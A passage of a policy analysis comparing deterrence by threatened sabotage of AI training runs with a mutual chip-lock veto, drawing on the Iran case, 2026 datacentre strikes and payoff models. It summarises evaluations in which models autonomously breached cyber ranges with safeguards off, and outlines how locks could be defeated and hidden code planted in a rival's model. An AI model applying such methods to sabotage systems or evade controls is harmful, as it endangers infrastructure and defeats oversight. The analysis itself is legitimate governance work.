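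Both findings can be true. Saddam may have wanted a bomb for years without organising a serious effort to build one, and the 1981 strike may have both delayed him and given him a reason to start. Iraq's secret programme ended because the country lost a war and then faced intrusive inspections, not because of the strike alone.

### How far the comparison goes

Iran was much weaker than the states that attacked it. It had no nuclear weapons, and by the second week of June 2025 Israeli aircraft could operate over much of the country. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that they appeal most when an attacker fears starting a larger fight. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other as safely as Israel and the United States bombed Iran. The Iranian case is therefore better evidence of what an attack does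 to a programme and to inspections than of whether one great power would dare to attack another.

The restraint was also one-sided. Iran accepted limits and inspectors in return for trade, while the United States put none of its own nuclear programme under the agreement. When Trump withdrew, the United States lost some of its knowledge of Iran's activities but remained as free to build as before. A country that abandoned a mutual veto over AI training would also lose its say over its rival's runs, so it would have more to lose by leaving. Iran's experience will still make it harder to persuade China to accept a mutual veto, because Chinese officials can see that Iran complied, that the United States left anyway, and that American attacks followed seven years later.

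A large datacentre would be harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, which uses little power and which Iran was able to build inside a mountain at Fordow. But enrichment leaves microscopic particles that cling to surfaces for years, and inspectors can wipe a wall and test the cloth. Crisis Group describes inspectors collecting environmental samples at one of two suspect Iranian sites in 2020. A finished training run leaves no comparable trace. An inspector who returned to a datacentre after 18 months could count the chips, but would have to rely largely on the owner's records to learn what they had been used for.

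Enriched uranium is also harder to replace than model weights. Iran can keep its 440.9 kilograms in only a limited number of places and must enrich more to replace any it uses or loses, while an AI developer can restore lost weights from a copy.

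## Which method is more likely to start a war

Threatened sabotage is probably more likely to lead to war between the United States and China, because if the threat fails to deter, one nuclear power must either attack the other's property or back down. Under a mutual veto, the worried state can block a training run by refusing to sign off on it. This arrangement could still lead to war, mainly if it broke down when the two governments already feared each other.

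### Attacks on poor intelligence

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique of MAIM that he wrote with Rehman and Karl Mueller, two colleagues at RAND. They doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. They expect each side to study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

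Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers gives examples of how a government could misjudge its rival. American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to build than its American rivals, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted their surprise. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms, which satellite images can't show. A government that has been surprised once may stop trusting reassuring reports and act on weaker evidence next time.

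A state afraid of sabotage also has good reason to spread false information understating its progress. A rival that uncovers the deception will no longer believe the state's honest reassurances. The spying is also risky. Arnold notes that botched missions nearly led to dangerous escalation in the Cold War, even though the superpowers tolerated some espionage.

### A false-alarm example

Even a good intelligence service can give mostly false warnings when real threats are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 large AI projects, 20 are real bids for dominance. State B's intelligence service flags 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the ordinary projects, which gives 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. If B attacked every project it flagged, more than five attacks in six would hit an ordinary project.

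B might attack anyway. Leaving aside the chance that the attack fails, these odds justify one if B thinks letting a real bid succeed would be more than 5.4 times (98 divided by 18) as bad as attacking an ordinary project. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence could easily think so. It would then decide, after careful thought, to attack projects it believed were probably harmless.

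B could instead wait for a second warning. If it were independent of the first and equally accurate, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 real bids and only about 10 of the 98 false alarms. But warnings from analysts who study the same satellite photographs are not independent, and B may not have time to wait.

Declared runs and inspections help B rule out ordinary projects. Suppose inspectors clear 900 of the 980 ordinary projects and mistakenly clear two of the 20 real bids. B's intelligence service can then concentrate on the remaining 98 projects. It flags about 16 of the 18 real bids and eight of the 80 ordinary projects.

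| What B relies on | Real bids flagged | Ordinary projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is a real bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Two independent warnings | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Inspections, then one warning | 16 | 8 | 67% |

In this invented example, inspections help by cutting the number of ordinary projects at risk of attack from 98 to eight. But B then overlooks about four real bids instead of two, unless it keeps spying on projects that the inspectors have cleared.

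Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections too, so either method could include them. But under a veto, A has to declare a large run before its chips will start, whereas the simplest form of MAIM requires no declarations. A false alarm also does much less harm under a veto. If B wrongly refuses to sign, A loses some months and can appeal to B with better evidence, but if B wrongly bombs a datacentre, A has to decide how to answer an attack on its own territory.

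### When waiting seems too dangerous

Uncertainty matters less if B has time to learn more, but in a race for superintelligence, B may believe that its last chance to act is about to pass. Mazarr and his colleagues point out that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could probably prevent the attack. This gives A a reason to hurry and B a reason to strike before it is sure.

Arnold describes how threats of sabotage could escalate. If state A thinks that state B is about to attack its AI project, A may attack first. To protect its training run, A would have to disable the missiles and cyber forces that threaten it, because destroying B's datacentres would not stop the attack. B would be very unlikely to see this as a limited dispute about computing.

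In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among five catastrophic risks of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and think a preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others.

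Fear that AI could disarm a nuclear power could also make nuclear weapons more dangerous, even if no one attacks a datacentre. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AI would do this easily, since submarines are hard to find and the weapons are not connected to networks that an enemy could hack. But a government that expected to lose its deterrent might let more people order a launch, or even build a "dead hand" system, which fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

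Mazarr thinks there may never be a moment that is the last chance to act. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with slow progress in fields such as biology, where even a very capable AI must wait for experiments. He adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden defeat. If this view is right, B has less reason to attack early, but also less need for MAIM. Mazarr concedes that leaders' perceptions matter at least as much as the facts, and that a single dramatic breakthrough could change those perceptions.

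### Accidents and other countries' attacks

Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons. If a cooling system broke down a week after B had warned A to stop, A would probably suspect B. Investigators might search A's networks and find software that B's spies had planted months earlier in case they needed it. B could truthfully deny causing the breakdown, but the planted software would make the denial hard to believe.

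A third country could also sabotage A's training run and leave B to take the blame. The prospect of sabotage may deter A whoever the saboteur is, but after an attack, A may retaliate against the wrong country.

A fault could cause suspicion under a mutual veto too, especially if the locks stopped a run that both states had approved. But B's inspectors would have a right to be there, and the two governments could examine the chips' records together.

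### Datacentres in the 2026 Iran war

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, drones damaged three Amazon datacentres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed direct hits on two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damage to one in Bahrain from a nearby explosion. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the giant companies that rent out computing. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

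According to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere by using backups or copying data that was still accessible, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The attacks support MAIM's claim that datacentres are vulnerable, but they also show that destroying a datacentre does little to information already copied elsewhere.

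Iran was not trying to stop a training run. Its Fars news agency said the aim in Bahrain was to find out how data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but Kahn found no public evidence of whether the strikes affected that work. A researcher at Georgia Tech doubts that these sites served the American military and thinks Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties with the United States.

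This mixture of uses would be a serious problem in a dispute between the United States and China. B might attack a site solely to stop a training run and unintentionally disable computers that A's armed forces rely on. Experts told Axios that American security agencies have little spare computing capacity to replace such losses, particularly in wartime (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026). A might then conclude that B was preparing a larger attack. Following Hendrycks's advice to build datacentres far from cities would protect city residents, but it would not separate A's military computing from its AI research.

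Datacentres soon became part of a wider exchange of reprisals. Around 11 March, a strike in Tehran reportedly hit a datacentre belonging to Bank Sepah. The bank pays Iranian military salaries, according to w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026). Iran's foreign minister promised retribution. On 2 April the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said they had struck an Oracle datacentre in Dubai and another Amazon site in Bahrain. They called the Bahrain attack their "first practical warning", according to The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain*, although the first drone attacks had come a month earlier. Dubai's government denied that the Oracle strike had happened, according to China Daily (2026).

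The Guards then threatened in a video to destroy OpenAI's planned $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). In July they claimed another missile strike on Amazon in Bahrain, in retaliation for American attacks on an unfinished nuclear power station. Amazon did not confirm the strike on its status page (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026).

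These attacks took place during a war, so they can't show that bombing a datacentre would start one. They are more useful as evidence about warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that early, limited attacks will show a rival what the attacker won't tolerate. Iran repeatedly announced its reasons, but the fighting continued and the two sides disagreed about which buildings had been hit.

The attacks also made governments and companies think about protecting datacentres. McGuire, the former Biden official, suggested missile defences for those in the Gulf, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* says the UAE is considering building some underground. Such hardening is a sensible response to drones, but supporters of MAIM want states to limit it. If A and B began hardening their datacentres, each might wonder whether the other was preparing a breakout.

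### Whether the race is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja blame most of these dangers on the race itself, and expect a known escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections to reduce them. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

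That example is of limited help because everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out the United States, so even an imprecise threat can deter such an attack. B's threat concerns research inside a building, and B may not know that A has crossed the line even after it happens.

They are right that the threat does not create B's motive for war, which is fear of A's superintelligence. Talking about an escalation ladder is also safer than leaving A to guess. But preparing to carry out the threat adds dangers, because B has to plant software in A's networks, keep its attack plans ready and object when A improves its defences. *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that states will not remain passive during a race but still concludes that MAIM is unlikely to be stable.

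The comparison also depends on what other options states have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why a race can look unavoidable. If neither state races, each receives a payoff of 3. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. If both race, each receives 2. Each state gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

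Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing raises the risk of disasters that would also harm the winner. Suppose those risks reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A state then does better by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same, though it should still race if it expects its rival to race. Each state therefore needs confidence in the other's restraint, which a mutual veto is supposed to provide. They also consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing, so their argument does not rule out MAIM.

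An unmanaged race is a fair baseline for judging MAIM (deterrence by threatened sabotage) only while the two governments cannot agree on anything better. Locks on chips are years away, but a system of inspectors and written approvals could start much sooner if both governments wanted it. MAIM may well be safer than having no understanding at all, but that is a weak reason to prefer it to a veto that both sides are willing to sign.

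Mazarr offers another alternative, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also disperse, hide and defend its datacentres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. B would gain less from attacking a well-protected industry, but it would also have no way to stop a dangerous training run. Because Mazarr doesn't expect one run to decide everything, he can accept this more easily than Hendrycks can.

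A mutual veto could work even if the states heavily defended their datacentres, because a lock on a chip works regardless of the defences around it. If the veto collapsed, though, a state that had let its rival build such defences would have given up much of its ability to intervene by force.

### How a veto could lead to war

Nobody has operated a mutual veto over AI, so its dangers are harder to document. The most obvious is a refusal during a crisis. A's licence might come up for renewal while the two countries' navies are confronting each other near Taiwan. If B refused to sign because of worrying test results, A would probably suspect that B was using the licence to extract concessions or to weaken A before a fight. Signing would be just as awkward for B, because its critics would accuse it of helping an enemy.

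A could answer by refusing B's next run, which would hurt nobody. The dispute becomes more dangerous if the locked chips also support A's armed forces, which is another reason to exempt chips that run finished models, as Aarne and Petrie propose. The states could agree to extend existing licences by 30 days when a crisis begins. But if A's run had less than 30 days left, A could provoke a crisis to finish it.

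Repeated refusals could stop every covered run in both countries. If A's $50 billion site loses its value over five years, a month of complete idleness would cost more than $800 million, though A could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. Neither state would be gaining on the other through large runs, so B would have little new reason to attack. But companies and generals who wanted to leave the agreement would put pressure on their governments, and each government would worry that the other was preparing to leave first.

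A withdrawn key would be more alarming. Because every covered run needs both signatures, A can stop B's runs by withdrawing its own key, but its own runs should stop too. B would have to work out why A had accepted that, and might be unable to on the first day. A might be replacing a key that a thief had copied, or protesting an earlier refusal. It might also have found a way around its own locks and be starting a breakout while B's chips sit idle.

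The agreement could reduce this danger by providing spare keys, a procedure for replacing stolen ones and a direct line between the officials who hold them. Inspectors could stay at the datacentres until a notice period ended. If A expelled them as well, B would have much better grounds for alarm.

Leaving an agreement does not usually start a war at once. Nobody attacked North Korea when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and seven years passed between the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement and the first bombing campaign. But neither departure made an opponent fear total defeat within months, as a breakout in AI might.

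### Time for talks

Under a mutual veto, the two governments can start talking when A files its plan in January and continue past 1 March for as long as they like. Under threatened sabotage, the training run continues while they talk. If B becomes confident about the run's purpose only on 15 June, 39 days remain before the run finishes. If B then spends three weeks seeking a second warning and reserves ten days for a covert attack, it has eight days left for diplomacy.

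B might have longer, since the finished model would not be superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, while Abecassis thinks it could take only days or weeks. Even if the longer estimate is right, A could copy the model to other datacentres as soon as training ended. B would have more time to negotiate, but would also have many more places to attack if negotiations failed. Mazarr and his colleagues think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

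A broken veto would usually leave more time than that. If A walked out without notice before starting its run, it would need 145 days to complete the run, plus the time it took to unlock or replace a million chips. There would be much less time if A waited until July, when B had already approved most of the run, and then broke the locks to finish the last three weeks. There could be none if A had been training on undeclared chips before it left.

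## Whether the threat or the veto would hold against a state that wants to race

Either method could restrain a cautious government. State A would be harder to restrain if its leaders believed superintelligence would determine their country's future and were willing to take large risks to get it first. They would look for the weakest part of whichever method they faced.

### What a threat needs

Abecassis's essay for MIRI gives seven conditions for State B to deter State A. Three concern the red line. A must be unable to get what B fears without crossing it, and B must be able to tell A where the line is and see A cross it. B also needs the means to carry out its threat and the will to use them. Finally, the threatened harm must outweigh what A hopes to gain, and A's leaders must be weighing harm against gain at all.

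Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's weakest point. The obvious place to draw it is at fully automated AI research, when A would already be very close to what B fears. AIs that write ordinary software one week could be designing their successors the next. A could also get there by "salami slicing", handing over a little more research to AI each month so that no single step seems worth a war. Drawing the line earlier is also a problem, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to be a better programmer will probably be a better AI researcher too, and its developers can't reliably predict how much better.

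Abecassis also finds a circular argument in the original proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage gives B the leverage to demand inspections. But B can't make a precise threat until it can tell when A has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to tell. B could instead threaten A's ordinary datacentres or its trade until A let inspectors in. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented, and that states have good reason to resist blackmail.

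Even a willing attacker might only cause delay. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to the last good version of a model if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A might also use several kinds of chips, with different operators who could cut the power before an attack spread. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He admits the sample is small, and the players have no special knowledge of real cyberweapons. Still, the exercises suggest that both states might race under constant sabotage, an outcome the debate tends to neglect.

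Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, worry mainly that B would lack the will to attack. A could deter an attack by promising massive retaliation, hardening its sites and hiding its progress, and B might then prefer some risk of future domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and a missile attack on a datacentre as outrageous, while MAIM needs them to hold nearly the opposite view. Delaney adds in a review for IAPS that China seemingly can't launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was not nuclear, which makes escalating to the higher levels more dangerous.

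### Vague lines and the speed of a recursion

Hendrycks answered the complaint about red lines in a post that Abecassis quotes. He wrote that one usable line would be a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, because a recursion would probably take months and rivals could detect and disrupt it.

A vague red line can also deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly which intrusion would lead NATO to shoot, yet Russia is probably more careful than if it expected no response. But this argument assumes a state that wants to avoid confrontation. A state eager to race would use the ambiguity to keep advancing, and would conclude from each step that drew no response that the next was probably safe.

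If a recursion took days, B might discover it too late. If it took many years, B could keep up on its own and would have little reason to attack. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice. An unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could still catch China unprepared, though he considers this unlikely because progress has been steady.

Stealing A's model may also be a less dangerous option for B than sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive. In the comments on their essay, a supporter of MAIM replies that theft is arguably a maiming attack itself, since it narrows the gap that makes the leader dangerous. That is a generous definition, because copying does nothing to make A's project safer, and if B can protect itself that way, A has less reason to expect anything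 worse. Copying the model also wouldn't help B much without enough chips to run it.

### A one-in-four estimate

In December 2025 Delaney assigned probabilities to the forecast that great powers will stop one another from racing. For simplicity he assumed that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

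The 25 per cent is closer to the chance of a struggle that ends with Washington conceding than to the chance that the threat deters. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks cause the delay, so his definition excludes the case where the United States holds back out of fear, which would be MAIM's greatest success. The first two premises alone give a 42 per cent chance of attacks that delay the United States by at least six months, whether or not it then gives way.

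A six-month delay to American projects might erase the American lead if China kept working, because Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind. But Delaney thinks China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Three premises at 80 per cent each would give 51 per cent, and three at 50 per cent would give 12.5 per cent. In the comments on his review, one reader put the chance of a working regime of low-level sabotage at about 60 per cent, but expected it to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Another doubted that senior party officials would ever feel sure enough of disempowerment to risk a war, because Chinese technology companies could always tell them that they were only slightly behind. None of these judgements is based on measurement, and they differ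 mostly over what a few Chinese leaders would believe, which foreign governments would also have to guess.

### When racing pays

A simple model shows how reliable a threat would have to be. Let *V* be what A gains by winning the race, after paying for it, and *p* the chance that B stops it. *C* is what A loses if B does stop it, including wrecked equipment and any wider fighting, and *S* is the value of holding back. A gets *V* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *C* with probability *p*, so racing pays when:

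(1 − *p*)*V* − *pC* > *S*

That is the same as saying that *p* is below (*V* − *S*)/(*V* + *C*).

If *S* and *C* are both zero, racing pays at any *p* below 1. This is the objection from Rehman and his colleagues that A might as well carry on. With other values, A becomes much easier to deter:

| Prize (*V*) | Cost of being attacked (*C*) | Value of restraint (*S*) | A races unless B's chance of stopping it is at least |
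|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 36% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 40% |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 93% |

Raising the value of restraint from 2 to 6 halves the chance of success that B needs. To get a similar effect from punishment alone, B would have to make an attack about ten times as damaging to A, which would bring a danger of war. An extra unit of *S* always does more than an extra unit of *C*, because A is certain to receive *S* but suffers *C* only if B succeeds.

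The value of restraint to A depends partly on whether B also holds back. Suppose restraint is worth 6 to A if B holds back and nothing if B races in secret. If A thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that B will hold back, *S* is 2. Inspections that convinced A of B's restraint would raise *S* to 6, which would do as much to deter A as doubling the reliability of B's threat. Abecassis would rather draw the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres. That should raise *p*, because B can see these from outside, but it should also lower *S*, because A would have to give up much ordinary AI.

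To stop A, B has to find out in time, decide to act and then succeed. If each step has a 90 per cent probability, given the ones before it, B's chance of stopping A is 73 per cent, barely enough for the second row of the table. A probability of 72 per cent at each step would be enough for the third row.

Deterring A is harder for B if sabotage only delays A, as Abecassis expects. If an attack leaves A with half the prize, and *V* is still 10 and *C* is still 1, A would get 4 even if the attack were certain, so it would race whenever restraint was worth less than 4. If restraint were worth 6, B would need a 67 per cent chance of carrying out the attack to deter A, instead of 36 per cent.

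Delaney describes a kind of sabotage that would make the prize less valuable. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model in its weapons. If this doubt cut *V* from 10 to 5, the chance needed in the second row would fall from 73 to 50 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to a nuclear first strike. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds the sum of the attacker's loss from launching it and the expected damage from retaliation, divided by the chance of disarming the victim. If launching the strike means a loss of 1 and retaliation a loss of 100, the prize must exceed 12 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and 910 when it has a 10 per cent chance. Hidden submarines keep that chance low. The paper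 argues that the winner of a race for AGI dominates the loser so completely that the loser has no credible second strike.

All of this assumes that leaders care only about average outcomes. Abecassis notes that governments often avoid gambles even when the expected outcome is good, which would help MAIM. But he also thinks that fear of a rival could make them take more risks than usual.

### How A could escape a veto

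Under a mutual veto, B needs little courage to refuse when A files its plan, because A's chips cannot run the plan until B signs. A has to act to get around that restriction.

A could tamper with the chips, and Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to do it: corrupting the factory, diverting chips to a secret site, and opening the devices inside a declared datacentre. One doctored chip might be enough to extract a finished model from the protected system, but a forbidden frontier run would take a great many, which makes the tampering easier for inspectors to detect. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every 1,000 very thoroughly. If A slipped 1,000 doctored chips through the factory, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one ended up in the sample. With 10,000, the chance would be over 99.99 per cent. Even with 10,000 doctored chips, A would need about 40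 years to complete the run it plans to finish in 145 days.

Factory tests don't protect against tampering after delivery. The devices should disable themselves when someone tries to open them, but Aarne and Petrie wouldn't trust this protection without inspections. They worry more about a firmware flaw, which they find hard to rule out and which might let A quickly free a very large number of chips.

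A could also seize the datacentre, since it stands on A's territory. Soldiers could expel B's inspectors in a morning. A would then hold the building, the power supply and the chips, but not B's key. If a technician needed an hour to free each chip, 1,000 technicians working ten hours a day would need 100 days to free a million. If A added each chip to the run as it was freed, the run would finish after about 195 days instead of 145. These figures are invented, and locks that destroyed the chips during removal would slow A much more. If A had already found a flaw in the firmware, it could avoid the 50-day delay.

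Formal withdrawal would release A from its promise but would not unlock the chips, unless the agreement said that they should unlock when a member left. A could switch to making chips without locks, but only gradually. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips within its borders, and that states could deliberately keep it that way.

If A broke out of the agreement, B still could not train on its own chips without A's signature. B could keep a sealed release code for them, but A would then have to trust B not to use it first. This is partly why Aarne and Petrie lean towards verification without locks, under which a state that detected cheating could resume training immediately.

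### A model of staying in

Aarne and Petrie test such agreements with a small game between two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an unrestricted race is worth *W*, while losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides. If one state cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race. Let *d* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first to cheat wins if it doesn't. Cheating pays when:

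*W* × (1 − *d*) × *w* > 1

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable upper limit for *W* and 10 per cent as a lower limit for *d*. At those limits, the first state to cheat would need a better than 74 per cent chance of winning to gain from cheating. If the cheating were detected quickly, the other state would start racing almost as soon, which should keep the cheater's chance nearer to 50 per cent. With *W* at 1.5, cheating would never be worthwhile if catastrophe were more than 33 per cent likely.

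Aarne and Petrie's figure for catastrophe starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They reason that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future the researchers had in mind and could lead to other disasters, such as a great-power war. Their figure for *W* is a compromise. A state that mainly wants to keep what it has would put *W* near 1, and one that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put it between 2 and 10.

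The result depends heavily on *W*, as they acknowledge. If *W* is 2, cheating is worthwhile once the chance of winning reaches 56 per cent. At 5, that threshold drops to 22 per cent, and even a state that was caught immediately could expect a better chance than that. They also acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a human rival than see AI destroy everyone. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74 per cent to 68.

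The same condition determines whether the leading state would join. A state that had an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement, and valued winning at 1.5, would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. The lagging state could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

The two models make different assumptions about how much a state wants to win. In the second row of the sabotage table, A values winning five times as much as restraint, whereas Aarne and Petrie assume at most one and a half times as much. If the sabotage model used their ratio, and being attacked did A no harm, A would give up the race once B had a one-in-three chance of stopping it, so even a mediocre threat would be enough. If their model used the higher ratio, A would break any agreement that depends on A preferring to stay in it. A would then hold back only because of the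 time it needs to defeat the locks and what it expects B to do in that time.

### Cheap refusals and expensive attacks

B will usually have to act on suspicion. Suppose B would lose 100 units if a dangerous run finished, 1 unit in ill feeling if it refused to sign, and 20 units if it attacked. B should refuse whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, but attack only when it thinks the chance is above 20 per cent. A can work this out too, so it will readily believe that B would refuse but have doubts about whether B would attack.

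B loses little by refusing a run, which is also the veto's weakness. B may consider every frontier run at least 1 per cent dangerous. If it refuses nearly all of them, A gains less from restraint and is more tempted to break the locks. In the sabotage model, a fall in *S* from 6 to 2 doubled the reliability that B's threat needed, and overusing the veto could do the same damage. The agreement could increase the loss from refusing, for instance by requiring a state that refuses a run to give up an equal amount of its own training. If the loss were 5, B would refuse only runs it considered more than 5 per cent dangerous. An attack needs no such rule, because B already has strong reasons not to launch one over a small suspicion.

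If A breaks the locks, B still has to decide whether to attack. But B would have far better evidence than under MAIM, because A would have trouble explaining why an ordinary commercial project required it to expel inspectors and cut open a million sealed devices. For locked chips, at least, this comes close to meeting Abecassis's three conditions for a red line, although his doubts about whether B could and would attack remain.

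### If attacks become cheap

Hacking may not stay expensive, because AI models are getting better at it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models by having them attack "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every run they completed, without human help. In April, a model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

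The Zero Energy range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build and, unlike earlier ranges, had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

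At $168 an attempt, B could try many times. If each attempt on a $50 billion datacentre had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts would give B a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, for about $50,000. But the attempts would not be independent, because A's security staff would notice some failures and close the gaps.

The range had no such staff. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other test conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no passwords or other login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. However, the test did not measure whether they could avoid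 detection, keep their access or cause serious damage on a live network, all of which covert sabotage of a training run would require.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation from September, gives some reason to doubt the threat of sabotage. The model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent on evasion tasks, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved to 100 per cent on simulated network attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need active defenders, because models are close to mastering passive targets. RAND also saw one model build on a break-in begun by another, which would make it harder to tell who had sabotaged a training run.

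A frontier developer may also be a much harder target than the victims of most current attacks. OpenAI said in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, which should make remote attacks harder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved was new. An intruder who got in would still have to do damage that the developer couldn't repair from a saved copy of the model.

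Attackers seem to have an advantage for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, quotes a senior official at the same centre who thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But MAIM mostly depends on the lagging state being able to threaten the leader, and the leader will usually have the best hacking models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the models that anyone can download about four months behind the best closed ones, and AISI cautions that they may not match the latest jumps as quickly. If B is behind, it would be using older tools to attack a project that A could defend with newer ones. B's human hackers might make up some of the difference.

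Easy hacking could also undermine a veto. According to Thesis9, AISI was struck that the Astra models did original security research, testing their own hypotheses and building their own tools. A could use such models to look for a flaw in the chips' firmware, and it would have the chips in its own buildings and could make as many attempts as it liked. The designers could search for flaws with the same models first, but A would need only one serious flaw that they had missed.

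B would also have less reason to save attacks for serious cases. If B lost only 1 instead of 20 by launching a covert cyberattack, it would launch one on a 1 per cent suspicion, just as it would refuse to sign, and A's engineers would have to work out why their run had failed.

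## How each method deals with undeclared computing power

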